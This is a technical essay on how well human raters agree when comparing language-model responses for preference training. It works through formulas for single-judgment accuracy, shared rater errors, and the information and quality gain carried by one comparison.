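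For text, the intraclass correlation was 0.24 for a single rater, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.30, and 0.74 for the average of about nine raters. For audio, the corresponding values were 0.31 and 0.81, and the differences between text and audio could be due to chance. The average of three or four text raters would have an intraclass correlation of about 0.5.

By this measure, about a quarter of the variation in single text ratings comes from people agreeing that some responses are better than others. The rest comes from differences in raters' strictness and taste, and from their mistakes and moods. No participant rated the same response twice, so the data cannot separate these.

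The intraclass correlation cannot be converted into an agreement rate for comparisons either. It depends on how much all 200 responses differ, while a comparison involves only the two responses to one prompt. It also falls when some raters score everything 20 points lower than others, even though this doesn't change which responses they prefer.

Participants saw or heard the two responses one after the other, and rated the second an estimated 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. When text raters picked a winner, the median gap between their two scores was 34 points, so this bias probably changed the outcome only in close comparisons.

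The researchers varied which response came first but coded participants' choices by position. Two people who preferred the same response therefore count as disagreeing if they saw it in different positions. One of the coefficients, Krippendorff's alpha for these choices with every disagreement counted equally, was 0.03 for text and 0.01 for audio. Because of the coding, these low values don't necessarily mean that participants hardly agreed on which response was better.

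With this coding, alpha would be near zero however much people agreed. Suppose two raters prefer the same response with probability *q* and there are no ties. If they see the responses in the same order, their codes match with probability *q*. If they see the responses in opposite orders, their codes match only when they prefer different responses, which has probability 1 − *q*. When both cases are equally common, their codes match half the time, which is the chance level, whatever the value of *q*. A second alpha, which appears to take the order into account and counts a tie as a partial disagreement, was 0.22 for text.

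Preferences also depended on whether people read or listened to the responses. Broukhim and colleagues found that readers and listeners gave the higher average rating to the same response on only 53 of 100 prompts. They agreed more often when the two responses' ratings were far apart. Some of what looks like taste may therefore depend on the setting in which people judge.

### Disagreement as noise

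Standard reward model training treats each label as a noisy measurement of one preference that all raters share. This is reasonable when raters are looking for the same thing and their mistakes are independent. If nine such raters each had a 30% chance of picking the worse response, the majority would still pick the better one 90% of the time. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) says that disagreement caused by inattention, unclear guidelines or errors is noise, and that researchers can generally resolve it by correcting mistakes or improving the task.

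Two earlier findings support this view. OpenAI's researchers almost always agreed about summaries after discussing them, and most of the inconsistency that Abercrombie and colleagues measured occurred within individuals.

Averaging labels from several raters cannot remove mistakes that the raters share. Many of Anthropic's crowdworkers did not notice broken web links, and adding more crowdworkers with the same habit would not have corrected this. Averaging also works badly when raters want different things. If 30% of raters firmly prefer brief answers, collecting nine labels per pair will identify the majority's preference more reliably, but a model trained on those labels will still give that 30% answers they don't like.

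### Disagreement as legitimate difference

Other researchers want to keep disagreement in the data. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that researchers should not discard it, because more than one answer can be plausible, and calls it "human label variation". Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, propose training automated judges to predict the share of people who would prefer each response. Such a judge could distinguish an 80/20 split from a 50/50 one. They tested the method on labels from Google's Gemini playing different personas, so their results show that a model can learn such shares but don't show that human disagreements are worth preserving.

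There is some evidence that individual raters have consistent priorities. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators compared writing by models with and without reasoning. One preferred the reasoning models on most qualities 70% to 80% of the time, while another preferred them overall only 37% of the time. In their comments, some put more weight on a clear narrative and others on emotional immediacy. For six of the seven, preference on one quality agreed with overall preference, with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.83. However, the researchers picked the best-matching quality for each person, and nobody judged the same texts again on another day. Someone who has just chosen an overall winner may also favour it on individual qualities.

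In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let people accept several responses instead of choosing one. Twenty Malaysians judged responses to 107 prompts about local life. Each prompt had three responses, which three people judged. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. One of the paper's examples is the question of when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

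The 79% is weaker evidence of distinct points of view than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted each response at random at that rate, at least two would have won a majority on about 80% of prompts. The result does show that people often find more than one response acceptable, which makes a forced choice between them less meaningful. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) distinguishes between the answers a rater would accept, the rater's errors and the effect of having to choose one answer. A rater who would accept both responses can reverse a choice between them without changing their mind about either.

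The main objection to keeping all disagreement is that it also keeps the mistakes. *NUTMEG* (2025) warns that models trained on every label are likely to give mistakes and hostile answers too much weight. Its method estimates how competent each annotator is and infers a separate label for each group of people, such as a demographic group. This preserves differences between groups while reducing noise. But the method could still treat a taste as noise if the people who share it are spread across the chosen groups.

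### Answers without a settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on older research about surveys and choices to argue that some labels do not reflect any existing preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions changed almost at random between interviews. Later work showed that people often form a preference while answering, based on whatever comes to mind. People may also choose A over B but give B the higher score, a mismatch like those Dsouza and Kovatchev found.

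Supporters of the standard approach can reply that unsettled preferences are still useful. Someone who chooses response A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and the Bradley-Terry model can represent it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for preferences that people form on the spot. They are concerned about raters who have no preference and raters influenced by irrelevant features such as wording or order. If people with no preference choose at random, their labels cancel out. If they pick the longer response to finish the task, their labels train the reward model to favour length.

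They also take it as evidence that inconsistency is not just random noise that inconsistent raters in PluriHarms gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, out of 100, than consistent raters did. Part of this link may come from the scale. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so harsh raters will tend to look more reliable.

Carelessness would be a simpler explanation for inconsistent answers. Ghafouri and colleagues argue against this because inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks, and raters' backgrounds and psychological traits explained little of the variation. But a rater can pass an occasional check and still skim a dull greeting.

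Retests cannot detect consistent differences in how people read the instructions. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, both may repeat every choice when retested. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the remedy depends on whether raters have different values or are answering different questions. A developer could personalize a chatbot in the first case, but should rewrite the instructions in the second. Asking raters what they were looking for would help tell the two apart.

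### Whether a rater's state shifts labels over time

Changes in one rater's judgments may also be systematic. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions could gradually change which responses raters prefer. For example, raters who read distressing material for weeks might begin to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

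They model this as a shift in the probability of choosing such a response. If strain affects a share *f* of labels and raises the probability by δ in those labels, the average probability across all labels rises by *f* × δ. With *f* at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, a pair that would have split 50% to 50% splits 53% to 47%, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.12 under the Bradley-Terry model. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the shift.

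Shared conditions could also make labels less informative. In one example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between raters in the same group is 0.1. The labels then carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among raters who compare model responses.

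The proposal is still a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. The evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and no study has shown that strain changes preference labels. The most direct of the paper's five predictions is that raters will favor validating responses more as they see more distressing content. Testing this requires records of individual raters' work, which companies seldom publish.

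Broukhim and colleagues found no change in average ratings over a session of 20 conversations, although participants worked faster as they went on. The researchers had removed distressing content, and a single session is too short to test for effects that build up over weeks.

High agreement would not rule out a bias towards comforting responses among raters under strain, because raters under the same strain could shift in the same direction. A retest under the same conditions could also miss the bias. Developers would be more likely to find it if they asked raters to judge the same pairs before and after a demanding period, and did the same with a group whose work had not changed. Random inconsistency should produce about as many reversals towards comforting responses as away from them. If strain makes raters favour comforting responses, reversals towards those responses should be more common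 than reversals away from them, and the difference should be larger among the strained raters than in the other group.

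## How accurate a single judgment can be, given the agreement rate

If two raters agree 73% of the time, a single rater picks the pool's majority choice between 73% and 84% of the time. The exact figure depends on how much harder some pairs are than others. The agreement rate does not show how often the majority choice is correct, because raters can make the same mistake.

### If every pair is equally hard

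Suppose that on every pair each rater has the same probability *p* of picking the response that most of the pool prefers. Two raters agree if both pick that response or both pick the other one, so the agreement rate *a* is

*a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2

For an agreement rate *a* of 73%, 2*a* − 1 is 0.46 and its square root is 0.678, so *p*, the accuracy of a single judgment, is 0.839, or about 84%. The agreement rate is 11 points lower because either rater can depart from the majority.

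Why the other 16% of judgments go against the majority doesn't affect this calculation, as long as each judgment comes from a rater drawn at random from the pool.

### When some pairs are harder than others

Let *d* be the majority's lead on a pair, meaning the share of raters who choose the more popular response minus the share who choose the other. It is 0 when the pool splits evenly and 1 when everyone agrees. Averaged over all pairs,

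Agreement rate = 1/2 + (average of *d*²) / 2

Accuracy = 1/2 + (average of *d*) / 2

Since *d* lies between 0 and 1, *d*² is at most *d*, so accuracy is at least the agreement rate. The square of an average is also at most the average of the squares, so accuracy is at most what it would be if all pairs were equally hard.

Accuracy equals the agreement rate only if every pair is either obvious to everyone or a coin flip. At 73% agreement, 46% of pairs would be obvious and 54% would be coin flips. A rater would get all the obvious pairs right and half of the coin flips, which is 46% + 27% = 73%. (An evenly split pair has no majority, so either choice counts as half right.)

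*From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) applies this model to text labeling in general and shows that kappa then estimates the share of easy items. With two equally common options, 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46, so an estimated 46% of items are easy. In one of the paper's examples, two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items. The 100 disagreements are all coin flips, and about 100 other coin flips should have matched by luck, so roughly 11% of the agreed items are noise.

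At 73% agreement, luck would account for 27 of every 73 agreements. If a developer kept only the pairs on which two raters agreed, 37% of the remaining judgments would still be coin flips. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman call their model a simplification because there may be more than one degree of difficulty.

### A model with gradual differences in difficulty

A more realistic model lets difficulty vary smoothly. Each rater perceives a difference in quality between the two responses, equal to the true difference (the average perceived by the pool) plus an error, and picks the response that seems better.

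If the true differences and the errors both follow normal distributions centred on zero, the agreement rate and accuracy depend on a single number, *r*. This is the correlation between the difference a rater perceives and the true difference. Two raters' perceptions have only the true difference in common, so they correlate with each other at *r*². Two such normal variables with correlation *c* have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*c*)/π, with the angle in radians. Applying this first to two raters and then to one rater and the true difference gives

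Agreement rate = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*²)/π

Accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

If two raters agree on 73% of pairs, *r*² is 0.66 and *r* is 0.81, and a single rater picks the response most raters prefer 80% of the time. Raters would split more evenly than 60 to 40 on about 14% of pairs, and at least nine in ten would prefer the same response on about 36%.

The table shows the results of these formulas for agreement rates of 63% (between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers), 73% (OpenAI's summary labelers), 77% (unscreened InstructGPT contractors) and 81% (MT-Bench with ties dropped).

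| Agreement rate | Lowest accuracy | Accuracy in the normal model | Highest accuracy | *r* in the normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 63.0% | 71.7% | 75.5% | 0.63 |
| 73% | 73.0% | 80.2% | 83.9% | 0.81 |
| 77% | 77.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 0.87 |
| 81% | 81.0% | 86.3% | 89.4% | 0.91 |

Sampling error widens these ranges. Anthropic's 63% has a margin of error of about 5 points, and agreement between 58% and 68% allows an accuracy from 58% to 80%. That rate also compares researchers with crowdworkers, so the formula works only if the two groups have similar preferences. If an agreement rate leaves out ties, the accuracy calculated from it is also a best case.

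### Narrowing the range

A researcher learns no more about how difficulty varies from three labels per pair than from two, because the agreement rate already determines how often three raters are unanimous. A fourth label adds information, because the researcher can then test how well the majority of three predicts another person's choice.

In OpenAI's Reddit project, taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If every pair were either obvious or a coin flip, the rate would have stayed at 72%. It would have risen to 75% under the normal model, and to 78% if all pairs were equally hard.

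If labelers and researchers count as one pool, the 72% and 77% imply that a single judgment is accurate between 80% and 83% of the time. But the lower limit is sensitive to small errors. If the majority's true agreement rate were 75%, accuracy could be as low as 76%.

The review of votes on the science site SciArena allows a rougher check. Zhao and colleagues called a vote wrong if most reviewers would probably disagree with it, which is close to the definition of an inaccurate judgment here. They called 9% of votes wrong and 17% debatable. If the wrong votes and half of the debatable ones went against the majority, accuracy was about 82%. If only the wrong votes did, it was 91%. The experts agreed with each other 82% of the time, which implies an accuracy of 82% to 90%. The two ranges are nearly the same, but the votes came from different people, and the reviewers could see each vote before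 judging it.

### Why the agreement rate is not a ceiling

Many researchers have assumed that a program cannot match people more often than people match each other. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), a study of how people and programs label the mood of tweets, was that agreement between annotators is roughly the upper limit on how well a program can perform.

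A program that always picks the majority's choice can match raters more often than they match each other. Two raters may disagree because either one departed from the majority, but the program disagrees with a rater only when that rater does. It therefore matches a randomly drawn rater as often as a single judgment is accurate. If raters agree with each other 73% of the time, the formulas imply that the program would match them 73% to 84% of the time, or 80% in the normal model. Doing better would require information about the individual rater.

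Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to show that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two simulated annotators sorted items into two classes, choosing more randomly on items near the boundary between the classes. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on 1,000 labels, half from each annotator, and tested it on 100 new items that both had labeled. Over 100 runs, kappa averaged 0.16 between the annotators and about 0.35 between the model and each annotator.

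These results match the formulas' predictions almost exactly. With the spread of difficulty in the simulation, two annotators should agree 58.7% of the time (kappa 0.17), and a perfect predictor of the majority should match each annotator 67.5% of the time (kappa 0.35).

The model could also exceed the agreement between two annotators when they had different thresholds for the same class. It fell short when a feature unavailable to the model had enough influence on the annotators' choices. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems exceeding agreement between annotators.

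On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 85% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4's rate is close to the 86% that a perfect predictor of the majority would reach in the normal model. Zheng and colleagues describe GPT-4 as reaching "the same level of agreement between humans". A program that agrees with humans only as often as they agree with each other is roughly as accurate as a typical rater, so it may still have room to improve.

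*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. The model was trained only on crowdworkers' choices, but using labels from many workers apparently averaged out some of their individual errors.

In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a test of whether a language model can replace a human annotator. They take several human labels per item, replace one with the model's label, and check whether agreement within the group drops by more than a small margin. They tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the default prompting method, and in 95 with the best method for each combination. In many of these cases,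 agreement rose after the swap.

A model that raises agreement may be a better judge of the majority's view than a typical person. But it could also raise agreement by making the same mistake as most people. Omar and colleagues say their test examines whether a model preserves the signal that annotators share, and they recommend it only when human agreement is clearly above chance.

### Errors that raters share

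Suppose one response in each pair is correct and the other contains an error. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves that annotators' average accuracy cannot exceed the square root of their agreement rate, as long as one annotator being right does not make another less likely to be right. At 73% agreement, that limit is 85%.

The proof counts only the cases in which two raters are both right. With two options, two raters who are both wrong also agree, and including these cases lowers the limit to 84%, the same as the highest accuracy in the table. For two raters drawn at random from one pool, the condition on how often both are right always holds on average.

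But the agreement rate gives no equally useful lower limit on correctness. If each rater picked the flawed response 84% of the time, they would agree 73% of the time. So 73% agreement is compatible with raters being correct from 16% to 84% of the time. Raters can agree more often because more of them make the same mistake.

Raters can share a mistake, as Anthropic's crowdworkers may have done when they often preferred responses with links that didn't work. The researchers had told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. If 80% of workers prefer a response with a fake link to a plain one without, two workers would agree 68% of the time, and 80% of their choices would favor the fake link. The majority of three workers would choose the fake link 90% of the time, and the majority of nine 98%.

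People's labels can follow this pattern. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied annotators looking for events of varying rarity. In most conditions, the majority made fewer errors than a single annotator. But in two cases where the events were extremely rare or extremely common, the majority made more errors, and its error rate rose with the number of judgments. The researchers expected this, because the majority of a larger group is more likely to be wrong when the average member is usually wrong.

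A reward model can learn shared errors too. Anthropic's model scored 86% on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but it was wrong with high confidence on three of them. In each, it scored a thorough but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. One of the misleading answers gave the number of presidential electors in the United States as 270, which is the number needed to win, not the total. People wrote that example by hand, so the model may have misjudged it because it differed too much from the model-written text used in training.

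Voters also reward features that make an answer look well researched. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from models that can search the web. Longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win. The researchers used a language model to check, in about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for.

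In a Bradley-Terry model, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones had 0.27. A one-unit advantage in either kind, on the study's standardized scale, raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. These are correlations, so responses with many irrelevant citations may also have had other qualities that voters liked.

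Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 of these comparisons. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the voters 68% of the time. This shows, as they argue, that voters were not choosing at random, but experts and voters would also agree more often than chance if both liked long lists of sources.

Not all raters reward citations this way. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging answers to research questions preferred more varied citations but fewer in total. They were also less likely to choose answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list. A reader can spot such a mismatch from the answer alone, but has to open the source to find that a citation is irrelevant. Whether raters make the same error may therefore depend on how much work it takes to notice the flaw.

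Language models used as judges also share errors. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that three models agreed with each other about 80% of the time but with people only about 70%. All three models favoured the second response, and one picked it more than 60% of the time, while people chose the first and second equally often. If the models saw the responses in the same order, this shared bias would have raised their agreement without making their judgments more accurate.

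### Preference compared with checked facts

The largest comparison of people's preferences with checked facts comes from Arena, which added a factuality score to its rankings in 2026. Its software extracted more than 2 million checkable claims from about 170,000 head-to-head comparisons, and search agents estimated the probability that each claim was true. About 87% of claims were true in ordinary chats and 89% in chats with web search.

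Models that voters preferred were only slightly more factual, and Arena calls voter preference and factuality "largely orthogonal", or nearly unrelated. Many of the most popular models dropped in the ranking as factuality received more weight.

This comparison uses models' average scores, so it doesn't show how often a single vote goes to the less factual response. Voters can also have good reasons to prefer a response that contains a false claim. A refusal contains no false claims but doesn't help, and a long answer may be more useful overall despite one mistake. Even so, a model's popularity is a poor guide to how factual it is.

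Raters may do better when they have the relevant facts. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared final answers from two versions of an assistant and could read the background information needed to judge them. They rated the two answers equal in 39 of 96 comparisons. In the other 57, they preferred the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times (72%, 95% interval 59% to 82%). A language model had assigned the scores, and the comparisons covered only eight distinct responses, so this is weak evidence about raters in general.

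Presentation, as well as correctness, can affect which response a user prefers. In one case from *DSArena* (2026), an arena for data analysis, a user asked for an analysis of survival data and preferred the report with the stronger charts. All three language models acting as judges chose the other report. Two of them pointed out that it handled incomplete follow-up data properly and did not treat a non-significant result as proof that two groups were the same. Another user with the same taste in charts would have agreed with the first, possibly without either of them noticing the statistics.

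### How often a rater makes their own usual choice

The same formulas apply to self-agreement, but the target is the response the rater would pick more often if asked many times, instead of the majority's choice. If a rater repeats 68% of choices, as in the three-day retest, a single choice matches the rater's usual one between 68% and 80% of the time, or 76% under the normal model.

With the rough estimate of 83% for self-agreement without ties, the accuracy of a single judgment ranges from 83% to 91%, and the normal model gives 88%. Both ranges could be too high if raters remembered their earlier choices.

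A rater may be sure about some pairs and undecided about others. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman asked people to mark metaphors in texts and revisit their markings four to eight weeks later, and some people withdrew some of them. The researchers took these to be hard cases on which people had resolved their doubts differently each time, and considered a coin flip a reasonable first model of such choices.

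A rater's self-agreement is not a ceiling on a model's accuracy either. Richie and colleagues point out that their first simulation would give the same result if one annotator had labeled the test items twice, because the two simulated annotators followed identical rules. A model that had learned one person's usual choices could therefore predict that person's next choice better than their earlier answer does. But it would also learn that person's consistent mistakes, such as always trusting an answer with many links.

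## How much selection one comparison carries

If two raters agree 73% of the time, one comparison gives between 0.16 and 0.46 bit of information about which response most raters prefer. Choosing a response this way changes the mix of outputs about as much as discarding the worst tenth of them, but it captures about 80% of the quality gain from a perfect choice between the two. The other figures are calculated from the agreement rate, not measured, and depend on assumptions about where raters make errors.

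### Information in one choice

Suppose either of two responses is equally likely to be the one most raters prefer. A choice that is always right carries 1 bit of information. A choice that is right with probability *p* carries

Information = 1 − *H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

*H* is the binary entropy, the uncertainty that remains after the choice. It is 0 if the rater is always right and 1 if the rater guesses at random. *Quizz* (2015), which describes a crowdsourcing system, measures its users' contributions the same way. It treats each user as a noisy channel and multiplies the information per answer by the number of answers.

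At 73% agreement, a single judgment is correct between 73% and 84% of the time. If a developer can't tell easy pairs from hard ones, the information in one comparison depends only on this average accuracy, and is between 1 − *H*(0.73) = 0.16 bit and 1 − *H*(0.839) = 0.36 bit.

A developer who knows which pairs are hard can get more information from the labels by giving those pairs less weight. If all pairs are equally hard, this knowledge doesn't help, and the figure is still 0.36 bit. If 46% of pairs are obvious and raters choose at random on the other 54%, the obvious pairs carry 1 bit each and the rest carry none, for an average of 0.46 bit.

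No other mix of difficulties falls outside this range. If *d* is the majority's lead on a pair, the information in one label is

1 − *H* = (*d*²/2 + *d*⁴/12 + *d*⁶/30 + …) / ln 2

This is a curve that bends upwards from 0 to 1 when plotted against *d*². The agreement rate fixes the average of *d*² at 0.46, so the average information is at least 0.36 bit, the curve's height at 0.46, and at most 0.46 bit, the height at the same point of a straight line between the curve's ends.

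Recording how strongly raters prefer a response is one way to find the hard pairs. In the mix of obvious pairs and coin flips, a label carries 0.46 bit if the developer knows which kind of pair it came from and 0.16 bit otherwise. If raters' strength ratings separate the two kinds, reducing every label to "chosen" and "rejected" could lose up to two thirds of the information.

A label also provides less information if the developer could have predicted it. In the Chatbot Arena check, experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in about 88% of battles. If the developer already knows this rate and which model wrote each response, an error-free label adds only 0.53 bit, and a label with 84% accuracy adds 0.16 bit.

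One experiment allows an estimate that does not depend on the agreement rate. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve summaries with small edits, then asked other people to compare the two versions. These people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, so one comparison gave 0.37 bit of information about which version the editor meant to be better. When the edit made the summary shorter, they preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, which gives 0.21 bit.

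Ties lower the average information per vote, because a tie suggests that the responses are close but doesn't show which is better. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, analyzed 57,477 Chatbot Arena battles, of which 31% were ties. If each decisive vote carried 0.36 bit about which response was better, the average vote, counting ties, would carry 0.25 bit.

The same vote gives a developer much less information about which model is better. If one model wins 60% of its battles against another, one vote carries 0.03 bit about which of them is stronger. Some models' results against each other form cycles, which a single score per model cannot represent. Xing also estimates the information lost this way, at about 0.0013 bit per comparison after allowing for sampling noise, which is small even compared with 0.03 bit.

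Sorting a list takes more comparisons when each one carries only a fraction of a bit. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, prove how many are needed to sort a long list when every comparison has the same probability of being wrong. By their formula, a judge with 84% accuracy needs about 3.4 times as many comparisons as a judge who makes no errors, and a judge with 73% accuracy needs about 7.8 times as many. People would probably need even more to sort real responses, because neighbours in the ranking are close in quality and therefore harder to compare.

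### Published estimates for related training signals

The closest published estimates are for answers that a program can check, not for human preferences. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* argues that a model trained by reinforcement learning receives roughly one bit per attempt, because each answer gets a single reward, whatever its length. In one of the company's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which gave it at most 320,000 bits in total. Training on example answers gives feedback on every token (a word or part of a word), so it supplies about 1,000 times more information per token when answers run to thousands of tokens.

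In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) refine the estimate. If a model makes *k* attempts at a problem and each gets a reward of 0 or 1, the rewards carry *k* times the entropy of a single reward, which is at most *k* bits. A model that succeeds 90% of the time gets only 0.47 bits per attempt, because the reward is easy to predict.

The entropy of the labels would be a poor estimate of the information in human preferences, because a rater who flips a coin produces labels with the full 1 bit of entropy and no information. Xing makes the same point about raters who don't look closely enough to see a difference. The expression 1 − *H*(*p*) avoids this problem because it subtracts the uncertainty from the rater's errors.

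Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, use "information" in another sense. They call a pair "high information" if its two responses differ enough in content, as measured by a program that compares texts. Training on such pairs often helped their smallest reward model, with 350 million parameters, but made little difference to those with a billion or more. This measure doesn't depend on the raters' choices, so it can't show how much information a choice carries.

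A small amount of information can still change a model a great deal. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes the puzzle that training works although a model may receive one success-or-failure signal for an answer of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Morris and colleagues raised a model's score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91% by training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes (208 bits). The model had already learned most of the mathematics it needed, and the training made it use that knowledge more often.

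### How far a choice shifts the outputs

Selection can also mean how far a choice moves the outcome from what a random pick would give. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely the selection makes an output, averaged over the outputs the selection produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, equal to about 1.44 bits.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes KL divergence as a measure of "how much optimization we have done". Its simplest example is drawing responses until one falls in an acceptable set. The KL divergence is then minus the natural logarithm of the share of responses in that set. Accepting only the better half, for example, gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

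To find the shift from choosing between two responses, give each possible response a rank *u* between 0 and 1, equal to the share of responses that are worse. A random draw is equally likely to have any rank. The better of two draws has rank *u* if one draw lands there and the other lands below it, which gives a probability density of 2*u*. The shift is

∫₀¹ 2*u* ln(2*u*) d*u* = ln 2 − 1/2 = 0.19 nat, or 0.28 bit

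This equals the shift from discarding the worst 18% of responses.

Now suppose the rater picks the better response with the same probability *p* on every pair, and let *d* = 2*p* − 1. The density becomes 1 + *d*(2*u* − 1), because the rater sometimes keeps the worse response. The shift is then

∫₀¹ [1 + *d*(2*u* − 1)] ln[1 + *d*(2*u* − 1)] d*u*

= [(1 + *d*)² ln(1 + *d*) − (1 − *d*)² ln(1 − *d*)] / (4*d*) − 1/2

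At 84% accuracy, *d* is 0.68 and the shift is 0.08 nat, or 0.12 bit. This is less than half the shift from an error-free choice, and about the same as the shift from discarding the worst 8% of responses.

Assuming constant accuracy is pessimistic, since raters should make fewer errors when one response is much better. In the normal model, where raters perceive the true difference plus a random error, the shift at 73% agreement is about 0.12 nat, or 0.17 bit. Accuracy in that model is only 80%, but raters rarely choose a very bad response over a very good one.

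### Quality gained

Suppose the quality of responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. The better of two random responses is on average *s*/√π, or 0.56*s*, above the mean. A rater whose perception of the difference has a correlation *r* with the true difference gains *r* times as much:

Expected gain = *r* × *s*/√π

At 73% agreement, *r* is 0.81 and the gain is 0.46*s*. Errors therefore remove 19% of the possible gain, but between 54% and 84% of the information.

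Rater errors reduce quality less than they reduce information because they fall mostly on close pairs. In this model, the two responses differ by 1.28*s* on average when the rater picks the better one and by 0.53*s* when the rater picks the worse one. The information calculation counts every error equally, while the quality calculation weights each error by the difference in quality between the two responses.

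A rater who is 84% accurate on every pair, however close, would gain only 0.38*s*. This rater is right more often than the rater in the normal model but gains less, because some of the errors are on pairs whose responses differ greatly. Raters agree less on hard pairs of Reddit summaries, which supports the normal model over constant accuracy.

The gain can also be measured by how often the chosen response beats a fresh random one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that the best of *n* responses does so at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, or two thirds of the time for the better of two. With a rater in the normal model at 73% agreement, the chosen response would win 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a random pick.

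The table shows all three measures for agreement rates of 63%, 73% and 81%. Difficulty is "known" if the developer can tell easy pairs from hard ones.

| Agreement rate | Information, difficulty unknown | Information, difficulty known | Shift, constant accuracy | Shift, normal model | Quality gained, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.05 to 0.20 bit | 0.20 to 0.26 bit | 0.04 nat | 0.07 nat | 0.36*s* |
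| 73% | 0.16 to 0.36 bit | 0.36 to 0.46 bit | 0.08 nat | 0.12 nat | 0.46*s* |
| 81% | 0.30 to 0.51 bit | 0.51 to 0.62 bit | 0.11 nat | 0.15 nat | 0.51*s* |
| No errors | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.19 nat | 0.19 nat | 0.56*s* |

Even when agreement is only 63%, one comparison achieves almost two thirds of the possible quality gain, while providing at most about a quarter of a bit of information.

For someone choosing a draft for their own use, the relevant rate is self-agreement. The 68% from the three-day retest gives a gain of 0.41*s*, and the rough estimate of 83% without ties gives 0.52*s*.

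### Differences that raters cannot see

The quality calculation is too optimistic if raters miss large differences. Xing distinguishes pairs that are "hard because close", where the responses are about equally good, from pairs that are "hard because hidden", where one response is much better but a rater would need time or expertise to notice. Either kind can split raters evenly, so the votes alone do not show which kind a pair is.

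In Xing's model, a rater's choice depends on the true difference between the responses multiplied by the rater's attention. When attention is low, the information in a label is proportional to the square of attention. A rater who is half as attentive therefore needs about four times as many labels to determine which response is better, and a rater with zero attention can't determine it with any number of labels.

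Suppose that in one of every ten pairs, one response has a hidden error that lowers its quality by 3*s*. Raters who can't see the error choose that response half the time, which lowers the average quality of chosen responses by 0.15*s*. This loss would not show up in the agreement rate, but it is larger than the roughly 0.1*s* lost to raters' ordinary errors at 73% agreement.

Anyone who compares long reports without checking their sources may miss errors like this. For such tasks, 0.46*s* measures only the gain in visible quality.

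### Choosing between two proposals that a model has already selected

A user often sees only responses that software has already filtered. Suppose a model writes 64 responses to a request and a scoring model picks the best. The software does this twice, and the user chooses between the two selected responses.

Choosing the best of *n* responses produces a shift of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats. For *n* = 64 this is 3.2 nats, the same shift as accepting only the top 4% of responses. Relative to the two proposals, an error-free choice by the user adds 0.19 nat, and a choice with 84% accuracy adds 0.08 nat. If the user's taste is unrelated to the score, the shifts add up and the user contributes between 2% and 6% of the total.

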